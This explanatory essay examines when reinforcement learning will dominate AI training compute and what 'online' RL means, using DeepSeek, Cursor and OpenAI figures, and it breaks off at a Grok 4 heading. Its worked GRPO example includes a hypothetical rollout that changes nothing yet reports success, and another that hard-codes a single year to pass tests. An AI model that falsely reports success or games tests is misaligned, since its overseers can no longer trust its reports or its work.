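# When reinforcement learning will take most of the compute used to train AI models, and when most of it will run online

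## How models are trained, and what the two forecasts ask

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train the model in stages by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and other data. Developers then use worked examples, human judgements and automatic checks to turn the model into a system that can answer a question or repair a program. One of these later methods is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at tasks and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely.

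RL for language models started as a fairly light adjustment towards answers that people preferred, and developers have since made it a main source of new ability in reasoning and programming. This change raises two forecasting questions: when will RL take more than half of the compute (the total arithmetic that chips perform) used in training, and when will most RL learn from data generated online? The answers depend on definitions, because "training" can mean one model's training or a whole industry's, and people use "online" for at least three different things.

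### What each stage learns from

Pretraining needs no labels. At every position in a document, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use because it continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) studied a small model at successive points of its pretraining. To test the model without further training, the researchers had to put eight solved examples in front of each maths question.

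Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but changes the data, so the model now imitates chosen example answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In pretraining and SFT, the model imitates a supplied dataset. In RL, the model writes its own text and receives a score for it. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human comparisons between answers. It may also be a verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes by running a unit test or comparing the result with a known answer. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists its three methods as SFT, preference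 tuning and RL with verifiable rewards, so a figure for post-training covers more than RL.

The order of the stages also varies. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek first applied RL directly to a base model, with no SFT. The answers were often correct but hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed together, so DeepSeek trained the model it finally released with SFT on a small set of example conversations, then RL, then SFT on filtered outputs, then RL again. Lambert describes how, by 2026, several developers were training multiple specialist models, each with its own SFT and RL, and merging them into one through "on-policy distillation", in which the final model writes its own text and is corrected using the specialists' predictions. This last step is hard to classify because the model learns from its own output, as in RL, but also copies a teacher, as in SFT.

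The line between pretraining and RL may not be firm. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, researchers pretrained a model of one billion weights on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and ran RL on the copies. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the model's success rate on grade-school maths from about 2% to about 18%. The result was fragile (for the early copies, the researchers reported the best of four RL runs), and on harder competition problems RL alone never caught up with SFT. Still, it suggests that running RL last is partly a convention. A developer could interleave RL with pretraining, and someone would then have to decide which compute to count as RL.

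### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the task is to repair a function that returns the wrong date on 29 February. The environment consists of a copy of the codebase in an isolated container, tools to read and edit files and run commands, and a grader, which here is a set of tests hidden from the model. A step of RL begins when the training program draws this task from a large collection and has the model attempt it eight times. Each complete attempt, including its reasoning and tool use, is called a rollout. The prompt is the same each time, but the attempts differ because the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities.

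The grader runs the tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Three rollouts pass. The average reward of the group is therefore 3/8, or 0.375, and the program subtracts it from each rollout's own reward to get what the field calls the advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

| Rollout | What the model did | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
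| 1 | Edited the wrong function | 0 | −0.375 | less likely |
| 2 | Corrected the leap-year check | 1 | +0.625 | more likely |
| 3 | Ran out of tokens | 0 | −0.375 | less likely |
| 4 | Hard-coded a single year | 0 | −0.375 | less likely |
| 5 | Replaced the function with a library call | 1 | +0.625 | more likely |
| 6 | Fixed the date and broke another feature | 0 | −0.375 | less likely |
| 7 | Took a long detour, then fixed the bug | 1 | +0.625 | more likely |
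| 8 | Changed nothing and reported success | 0 | −0.375 | less likely |

The update then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts 2, 5 and 7 and lowers it for tokens in the other five. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so the update reinforces the pointless detour in rollout 7 along with the fix. Over many tasks, detours should appear more often in failures than in successes, and the noise should mostly cancel.

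This is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second network of about the same size to estimate how well the model should do on each task. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. A clipping rule also limits how much one batch can change the model.

The original version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in the example would turn +0.625 and −0.375 into roughly +1.29 and −0.77. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, dropped this division when training the coding model described in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), because it magnifies trivial differences in behaviour when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct. The choice may not matter much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri,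 Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of scaling the advantage on maths problems and found that they performed similarly.

If only one of the eight rollouts had passed, the subtraction would have given it an advantage of +0.875 and each failure only −0.125, so a rare success gets a strong push. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the tests, even though generating the attempts had used compute. This happens often. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had to skip roughly half of the maths problems in each batch of one experiment because the model's answers to each of those problems were all right or all wrong.

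A real run repeats the step thousands of times over many tasks at once. DeepSeek trained the first of its two models for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long, or up to twice that late in training.

### The first question: more than half of which compute?

The first question is when RL will use more than half of all training compute. RL compute includes generating the rollouts, grading them and updating the weights. The total also includes pretraining, SFT and any other training. Measuring compute in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money gives different answers, but the scope needs to be settled before the unit.

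For a single model, the total has to include all the compute used to produce the weights that users receive, even compute that another company used. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, added a short round of SFT and then ran RL. Most of Cursor's own compute could have gone to RL even if most of the total went to Moonshot's pretraining.

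For one laboratory, the total is all the training compute it uses in a given period. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units to pretrain a base model, then builds three successive models from it, running 40 units of RL on the original base model for each. RL makes up 40 of the 140 units behind any one model, or 29%, but 120 of the laboratory's 220 units, or 55%. RL can also take most of a model's compute but less than half of the laboratory's, for example when the laboratory releases such a model in the same year that it pretrains a much larger successor.

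The industry figure is the sum of all laboratories' compute, so the few with the largest budgets determine it. A smaller developer that passes the halfway mark early hardly changes the total. The answer also depends on whether the forecast is about the first model to pass that mark or the point at which passing it is normal. A single specialised coding model could settle the first question but would be very little evidence about the second.

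### The second question: three meanings of "online"

The second question is when more than half of the compute spent on RL will go to learning from data generated online. The answer depends on how "online" is defined.

In the technical literature, "online" usually describes how fresh the data are. Lanchantin and colleagues measure freshness on a scale. During RL, one copy of the model generates rollouts while another receives the weight updates, and the system periodically overwrites the first copy with the second. Let *s* be the number of updates between overwrites. When *s* = 1, every rollout comes from the current model and training is fully online. If the system never overwrites the generating copy, *s* is infinite and training is offline. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online.

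Large runs are seldom exactly at 1. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches with one update each, so by the last batch, the outputs came from a copy of the model that was 15 updates old. Cursor generates rollouts and updates weights simultaneously (asynchronous RL) and can swap in new weights during a rollout, so the end of an attempt may come from a newer model than its beginning. These delays are too small to justify calling either method offline. *RL on fresh rollouts* is a reasonable name for any run in which the model being trained, or a very recent copy, keeps producing the data. It is less clear how to classify schemes that train on a whole dataset, generate a new one with the improved model and start over.

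"Online" can also describe what the model interacts with during rollouts. In *RL in live environments*, training has the model act on real websites or services that other people are also using and that nobody can reset between attempts. Rollouts from live environments aren't necessarily fresh. A developer might have an agent search the real web once, then train on the stored record for a month.

The third and strictest meaning is *RL from deployment*, in which the data come from real users' work with a released model. The developer gives those users the updated model and uses their reactions for the next update.

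Three cases show how much the senses of "online" above differ. The first, preference training on a stored dataset, is not online in any of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method for this, called DPO. The developer samples answers to each prompt, has people mark the better of two, and trains the model on the resulting pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The model generates nothing during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to a research agent, using about 21,000 pairs built from the agent's best and worst attempts. Those attempts came from the version of the model that had just finished SFT, so the data became out of date as soon as DPO began to change the model.

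*OffSeeker* classes DPO as a widely used offline RL method, and it seems right to count it as RL. Excluding DPO would nearly settle the second question in the freshness sense, because methods like GRPO generate their own rollouts during training. The algorithm alone doesn't determine whether training is online. Lanchantin and colleagues ran the same DPO objective at *s* = 1, which made it fully online.

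The next example is a coding agent trained in a simulated repository. Cursor trained Composer 2 this way, in environments that imitate real sessions in its editor and provide the same tools. The rollouts are fresh, but the repository is a copy and no customer is waiting for the result.

The last case is Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, which proposes edits while a programmer types and learns from whether the programmer accepts them. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe giving the model a positive reward for accepted suggestions and a negative reward for rejected ones. They also explain that fresh data requires deployment, because after an update all the suggestions on record come from the previous model, and the only way to get suggestions from the new one is to put it in front of users.

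| Case | Fresh rollouts | Live environment | From deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training on a stored dataset | no | no | no |
| Coding agent in a simulated repository | yes | no | no |
| Code completion updated from acceptances | yes | yes, a real person's editor and code | yes |

The three senses of "online" in the table don't always build on one another. A company could train once a month on old usage logs and release the updated model to its users, in which case it would be learning from deployment, but on stale data. An agent could practise on live websites without any users involved. Anyone who forecasts a date for "most RL online" has to say which sense they mean, because otherwise two people could agree on the date and expect different things.

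### Why the answers matter

Pretraining is much better understood than RL, so as RL takes more of the training budget, forecasts of AI progress depend more on newer and more limited evidence. Researchers have long predicted the results of large pretraining runs from small ones. Khatri and colleagues observe that RL has had no comparable method, and after more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments they propose one, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards a ceiling. When they fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, it closely predicted the second half. This is encouraging, but the result is for extrapolating one recipe on held-out maths problems, and it doesn't measure how much a dollar of RL adds to general ability.

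The balance also affects which chips developers need. An RL run spends much of its time generating text, and Meta's *LlamaRL* (2025) reports that memory limits the speed of this phase more than arithmetic does. Meta's engineers therefore moved generation onto separate processors. A shift towards RL should raise demand for hardware suited to serving models, even if total arithmetic stays the same.

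RL from deployment also makes it less clear when a model is finished. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for its code-suggestion product and puts each through offline tests, internal use and an experiment on users, so there is a fixed model to examine before release. With RL from deployment, the model keeps changing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports releasing a new version of Cursor's coding agent as often as every five hours, after an automatic check for regressions. At that pace, an outside evaluator who needed two weeks to test a version would publish findings about a model that had since been replaced more than sixty times.

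## How RL's share of training is counted

A developer can measure an RL run by the arithmetic operations its chips performed (FLOP), the hours it used the chips, or the money spent on them. For the same model, RL can make up more than half of training by one of these measures and well under half by another. Its share also depends on what the total includes. DeepSeek's first reasoning models are a good test of how much these choices matter, because outsiders estimated their RL compute months before DeepSeek disclosed it.

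### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

The link between FLOP and chip-hours is utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chip-hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization}$$

RL usually has lower utilization than pretraining because it spends much of its time generating text. The Epoch AI study *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and SFT and 5–20% for RL.

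Suppose a developer uses Nvidia H800 chips, each of which can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It runs pretraining for a million chip-hours at 25% utilization and RL for another million at 12.5%. Pretraining then takes about 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP and RL about 4.5 × 10²³, so RL accounts for half of the chip-hours but only a third of the FLOP. To raise RL's share of the FLOP to half, the developer would have to double the length of the RL run, which would then take two thirds of the chip-hours.

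| Pretraining utilization | RL utilization | RL's share of FLOP when chip-hours are equal | RL's share of chip-hours when FLOP are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 33% | 67% |
| 35% | 5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 15% | 20% | 57% | 43% |

The second and third rows combine the extremes of Denain and Wu's ranges. Their appendix gives a different range for RL, with 1% and 10% as the 10th and 90th percentiles. With equal chip-hours and the geometric midpoint of each range, RL accounts for about 30% of the FLOP under the main text's range and about 12% under the appendix's.

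If RL's chip-hours double relative to pretraining's every six months, and RL has half of pretraining's utilization, RL reaches half of the FLOP six months after it reaches half of the chip-hours. If RL has a seventh of pretraining's utilization, as in the second row, the delay is about 17 months.

RL's share of spending matches its share of chip-hours when RL and pretraining use the same chips at the same price, but both can differ. Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. If a developer generated rollouts on chips at the bottom of that range and pretrained on chips at the top, it could use equal chip-hours for both and spend only a third of the money on RL. On the other hand, some of RL's costs involve hardly any arithmetic on AI chips. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the part of the system that runs code and matches answers doesn't load a model into the chips' memory, but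 DeepSeek's engineers found it slow enough that they had to overlap it with generation.

FLOP seem the right unit for comparisons with scaling experiments, which relate results to the amount of arithmetic performed. Chip-hours or dollars are better for measuring where developers put their resources, since an idle chip costs as much as a busy one.

### DeepSeek's two reasoning models

Two widely repeated figures for DeepSeek's RL compute as a share of pretraining differ by a factor of five. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, the model DeepSeek trained by RL alone, and put this at 3.75% of pretraining. Ege Erdil estimated about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the same stage, or roughly 20% of pretraining, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, published shortly after R1's release in January 2025.

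The gap must come from the inputs. One figure is in chip-hours and the other in FLOP, but this difference in units can't explain the gap, because RL's lower utilization makes its share smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours, and here the FLOP figure is larger.

Erdil began with the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per active weight per token, and V3 saw 14.8 trillion tokens:

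$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

For RL he used 8 operations per active weight per token. Four are for generating the token, twice the usual number because V3's attention mechanism needs unusually much arithmetic, and four are for the backward pass that updates the weights. He took the number of steps (8,000) and the average length of an answer (4,000 tokens) from graphs in DeepSeek's paper. The paper didn't then give the number of answers per step, so he borrowed it from DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each:

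$$8000 \times 1024 \times 64 \times 4000 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 8 \approx 6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Erdil correctly called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account published in *Nature* that September, gives the training cost in its supplement. The batch size in the paper's expanded version comes to 512 answers per step, whereas Erdil had assumed 65,536. The run took somewhat more steps than he thought, but it still produced only about a hundredth of the answers he had estimated.

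With the disclosed numbers, Erdil's formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining. This estimate is rough, because answers grew longer late in the run and their average length may be well above 4,000 tokens. The formula also leaves out the passes that a reference copy of the model makes over each answer. Even tripling the estimate would leave it below 1% of pretraining.

DeepSeek's own cost table supports the chip-hours figure. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining. R1-Zero's training therefore used 3.8% as many chip-hours as pretraining, in line with Khatri and colleagues.

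| What the count covers | Amount | Ratio to V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero in FLOP, with Erdil's batch size | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| R1-Zero in FLOP, with DeepSeek's batch size | about 6 × 10²¹ | about 0.2% |
| R1-Zero in H800-hours | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| R1's own training in H800-hours | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| R1-Zero, data for SFT, and R1 in H800-hours | 147,000 | 5.5% |

R1-Zero's RL used nearly 4% as many chip-hours as pretraining, but perhaps only 0.2% as many FLOP. Together, these figures imply that the RL run used only 1–2% of the chips' peak speed, or a few percent if the answers were longer. That is below the 5–20% in Denain and Wu's main text but within the range in their appendix.

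A likely reason for R1-Zero's low utilization is that chips that had finished shorter answers had little to do while the longest ones were still being generated. DeepSeek took about 18 minutes to generate each batch of 8,192 answers and update the model. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Erdil gives for DeepSeek's public service, a single answer of the maximum length would take 11 minutes. Newer systems that overlap generation and updates should keep chips busier, so R1-Zero's utilization is probably a poor guide to a run in 2026.

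Erdil's cost estimate was much more accurate than his FLOP estimate. He estimated that everything DeepSeek did after V3 cost about $1 million, and DeepSeek disclosed $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. He greatly overestimated both the number of answers and how efficiently the chips worked, and the two errors partly cancelled. He had dismissed a utilization of about 5% as unrealistically low.

Other conversions from chip hours to FLOP are also weak because they rely on an assumed utilization rate. Nvidia disclosed that the RL stage of its model Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours of H100 chip time. Epoch AI later converted this to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilization, but warned that utilization might differ for RL. At 3% utilization, the same hours would give a tenth of that figure.

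Most published percentages are also ratios to pretraining, not shares of the total. The difference is negligible for small numbers, since a ratio of 3.8% is a share of about 3.7%. But RL that uses 50% as much compute as pretraining is only a third of the two combined, and RL takes more than half of the total only when it exceeds pretraining and everything else together.

### Which compute belongs to a model

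CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported DeepSeek's $294,000 figure as the cost of training R1. That figure excludes the base model, V3, which DeepSeek says cost $5.576 million at the same hourly price. Including V3 brings the total to nearly $5.9 million, and the work after V3 makes up about 5% of it.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, also has a table of training costs whose rows cover different parts of training. It lists $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, which covers the whole official run, and $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which covers only the RL stage. The table omits the cost of M1's further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens.

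When several models share a base, its compute counts towards each model's total but only once towards the laboratory's. Denain and Wu follow this rule when they add up a company's training runs. Suppose a laboratory builds *n* models on a base that took *B* units of compute, and gives each model *r* units of RL. Ignoring other training, RL is more than half of each model's total when *r* > *B*, but more than half of the laboratory's total when *r* > *B*/*n*. With four models, RL takes most of the laboratory's compute once each RL run uses more than a quarter as much as pretraining.

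Like Cursor with Composer 2, Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra on another developer's base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Pretraining that base took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI estimates that RL was under 1% of the model's total training compute, though it could be a large fraction of the compute Nvidia itself used. An industry total should count Meta's pretraining once, under Meta. Cursor said that post-training Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining its base model. That comparison explicitly includes the base, but post-training covers more than RL.

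SFT on text that an RL-trained model wrote is harder to classify, as R1 shows. DeepSeek started R1 from the V3 base rather than from R1-Zero's weights, but it prepared R1's first SFT examples from answers that R1-Zero wrote. A partly trained R1 then wrote about 600,000 of the 800,000 examples for a second round of SFT. DeepSeek also reused part of V3's SFT data for R1, and V3's own post-training had already drawn on the R1 series.

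Counting every stage that changed the weights of the released model or its base, plus the generation of data for those stages, gives a definite total. Trying to trace every influence becomes circular. Under the weights rule, R1's total excludes R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours, apart from the small part used to generate examples, and R1's own training comes to about 1.5% of pretraining. Including R1-Zero as a necessary experiment raises the figure to about 5%. Either choice is defensible, but anyone giving an estimate should state which one they used.

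A count that follows the weights misses the RL behind distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned base models from the Qwen and Llama families on its 800,000 examples, and the RL count for those models is zero even though they acquired their reasoning from RL. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned from data generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, then had a 90-step RL stage that Epoch AI puts at less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. If developers come to train one large teacher by RL and release a dozen students, a survey of released models will make RL look rare. The laboratory's total avoids this because it includes the teacher's run, and adding the teacher's RL to each student as well would count it many times.

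How RL on ordinary text is classified could matter more than any of this. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the Chinese company Tencent that splits web text into sentences and has the model reason about what comes next before it writes the next sentence. A second model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the real continuation and 0 if it doesn't. In a variant, the model fills in a missing sentence from the text on both sides. Training starts with SFT, which teaches the model to follow instructions, and then uses GRPO with eight attempts per sentence. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, a model with 4 billion weights scored 59.7% after SFT and 64.8% after the RL.

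The method uses pretraining data, but the model learns from its own rewarded attempts, so it counts as RL under the usual definition. It also uses a lot of compute per sentence. Suppose a sentence has 25 tokens and the model makes eight attempts of 1,000 tokens each (Li and colleagues allow up to 8,192 per attempt). The attempts then total 8,000 tokens, 320 times as many as the sentence. If operations per token were about equal, applying the method to just 1% of a pretraining corpus would take around three times as much compute as ordinary pretraining on all of it. RL would then take more than half of a developer's training compute even if the developer had built no new coding or research environments. People who expected the crossover to come from agents practising tasks might not accept that it had happened.

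### Experiments, failed runs and "workloads"

The figures so far mainly cover the runs that produced a model, but developers also use a lot of compute on other work. DeepSeek states that V3's cost excludes earlier research and test runs. It also tested R1's training on a smaller model, with 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips. The cost table lists only H800-hours, so it leaves those tests out. The largest run in the RL study by Khatri and colleagues used at most a quarter of the study's total GPU-hours.

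*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives elapsed time to try to capture more of this. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, including about 9 days of post-training. The researchers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings because theory gives less guidance for post-training, especially RL, than for pretraining. Post-training took about 16% of the total time, but the successful RL run alone would account for a smaller share, because the 9 days also include SFT, preference tuning, and repeated attempts that contributed nothing to the final weights.

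Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute went to final training runs, the ones that produced released models. For OpenAI, they reused Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which combined press reports of the company's 2024 spending with the estimated cost of models it released up to March 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about three months later and converted those models' FLOP into dollars. To get a range, they drew utilization and chip prices at random 50,000 times.

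| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. The exact shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the denominator still includes research spending on those models. The figures are also shares of spending. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, final runs would have a larger share of the FLOP.

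I would trust the general finding more than any of the three percentages.

The pattern holds across companies of very different sizes, but the OpenAI data are from 2024, and the balance between experiments and final runs may have changed since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

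This makes "training workloads" a risky phrase in a forecast. The disclosures about individual models are relevant evidence if the phrase means final runs, but if it means everything that a laboratory's research chips do, they cover perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the total, and no public figures divide the rest between RL and pretraining. Even the broad categories are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that reports split OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute into $3 billion of "compute to train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization", without clearly explaining the difference.

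Suppose final runs take 10% of a laboratory's R&D compute and RL takes 20% of the compute in those runs. If RL also takes 60% of the compute for experiments and other work, it takes 56% of the laboratory's R&D compute overall, even though pretraining and SFT still take 80% of the compute in the final runs of its released models. It is just as possible for RL to take most of the compute in final runs while most of the experiments test new ways to pretrain.

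## What developers have disclosed and outsiders have estimated

The developers that have published the most about their RL compute mostly don't have the largest training budgets. DeepSeek, Nvidia, Microsoft and Cursor have each released enough information to roughly estimate the ratio of RL or post-training compute to pretraining compute. OpenAI and xAI have shown how fast their RL compute grew, but not how much they started with. The figures for Google and for Alibaba's Qwen models come from a research firm, and the main clue about Anthropic is a remark its chief executive made in January 2025.

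The ratios below divide the compute described in the third column by the compute that went into pretraining the base model.

| Date | Model | What the figure counts | Ratio to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1-Zero | RL, in chip-hours | 3.8% | disclosed |
| early 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | RL, in FLOP | under 1% | estimated from disclosed chip-hours |
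| early 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | RL, in FLOP | under 0.01% | estimated from disclosed settings and a graph |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | post-training | likely under 5% | outside estimate |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | RL | unknown, but ten times o1's RL compute | inferred from a chart |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | RL | unknown, but ten times Grok 3's RL compute | company claim and an unlabelled chart |
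| late 2025 | Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | post-training, in elapsed time | about 19% | disclosed |
| January 2026 | Qwen models (Alibaba) | post-training | about 5% | outside estimate |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | post-training | over 100% | disclosed, no unit given |
| March 2026 | Composer 2 (Cursor) | all of Cursor's own training | about 300% | disclosed by an executive, no unit given |
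| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | all of Cursor's own training | about 570% | disclosed, no unit given |

The values in the last three rows are far higher than the rest. All three come from one company, which built at least two of the models on a base model that another developer had pretrained.

### The small figures of early 2025

Outsiders can sometimes estimate RL compute from very little information, as Epoch AI did for Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft reported 90 RL steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each, and Epoch AI read an average length of about 10,000 tokens per attempt off a graph. That makes about 460 million tokens. At 6 operations per weight per token, for a model with 14 billion weights, the RL stage comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The average length could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but RL would still be a negligible part of this model's training.

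The figures for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are a poor guide to what is typical at the leading laboratories. Both models first learned by SFT from another company's reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 in Llama-Nemotron Ultra's case), so neither total includes the RL used to train that earlier model. Both also scored well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI observes that a good score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL a model received.

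Epoch AI still used these cases to estimate how much RL compute went into OpenAI's o1 and o3. It argued that the amount was probably not many orders of magnitude below the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, because two less prominent models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had already used more than 10²³ FLOP for RL. That argument is now weaker, because DeepSeek's later disclosure puts R1-Zero's RL nearer 10²² FLOP and Nvidia's figure depends on an assumed utilization. RL compute may have started lower than Epoch AI thought, and so had further to grow before it could rival pretraining.

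Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI that spending on RL was "small for all players", that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He had a reason to promote the last claim, since a company that raises money to buy chips benefits when investors expect more chips to bring large gains. Anthropic benefits less from the claim that spending was still small, and Amodei could check that claim against Anthropic's accounts, though he was presumably guessing about other companies.

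Epoch AI converts Amodei's "hundreds of millions" of dollars into more than 10²⁶ FLOP by scaling up from the cost of DeepSeek-V3. It has also estimated that all of Grok 4's training cost about $490 million. Spending as much on RL as Amodei described would therefore have matched the largest pretraining runs of 2025. But he was describing an ambition, and his essay is not evidence that anyone reached it.

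### OpenAI's tenfold step

When OpenAI presented o3, it showed a chart of accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. The final o3 had ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured, but Epoch AI makes a good case that it was RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. If the axis showed total training compute, that version would have had too little training to do competition mathematics, and OpenAI would have had no reason to train a series of o1 models from a base model that had barely started pretraining.

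Calculating the share after a tenfold increase requires knowing the starting point. Epoch AI suggested R1 as a rough stand-in for o1 because the two had similar scores. The next table applies a tenfold increase, on the same base model, to the three figures for R1-Zero (0.2%, 3.8% and the early estimate of 20%) and to two round numbers.

| RL's ratio to pretraining before the step | Ratio after a tenfold step | RL's share of the two combined |
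|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 3.8% | 38% | 28% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 200% | 67% |

The estimate current in spring 2025 implied that o3 could already have used twice as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but the corrected figures imply much less RL. o1 may also have differed greatly from R1. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably the larger model, since it cost much more to run, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficiently OpenAI trained it.

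The table assumes that pretraining stayed the same, and there is some evidence that it did. Kourabi and Patel write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more RL. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and AI, and their article cites no confirmation from OpenAI. If they are right, the ratio of RL compute to GPT-4o's pretraining compute rose by the same factor as RL compute over that period.

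Kourabi and Patel also describe "mid-training", in which developers continue next-token training on a finished base model to add recent knowledge and prepare it for RL. Meta used a trillion tokens for this in a recent coding model, and Kourabi and Patel expect that OpenAI uses five to ten times as many. This compute belongs with pretraining in the total. Some mid-training text consists of recorded rollouts from earlier RL runs, so the same rollout may add first to RL compute and later to pretraining compute, when a model trains on it as ordinary text.

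RL's share of training compute probably rose with GPT-5, mostly because the model needed less pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI illustrates this with hypothetical figures for GPT-4.5 of about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. It suggests that with newer reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining, though its estimate of this tenfold saving rests on limited data. Post-training spending in this example rises from 1% of pretraining spending to 10% without increasing in dollars.

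According to Epoch AI, that 1% was normal before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, when most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI gives no ratio for GPT-5.

### Grok 4 and its launch chart

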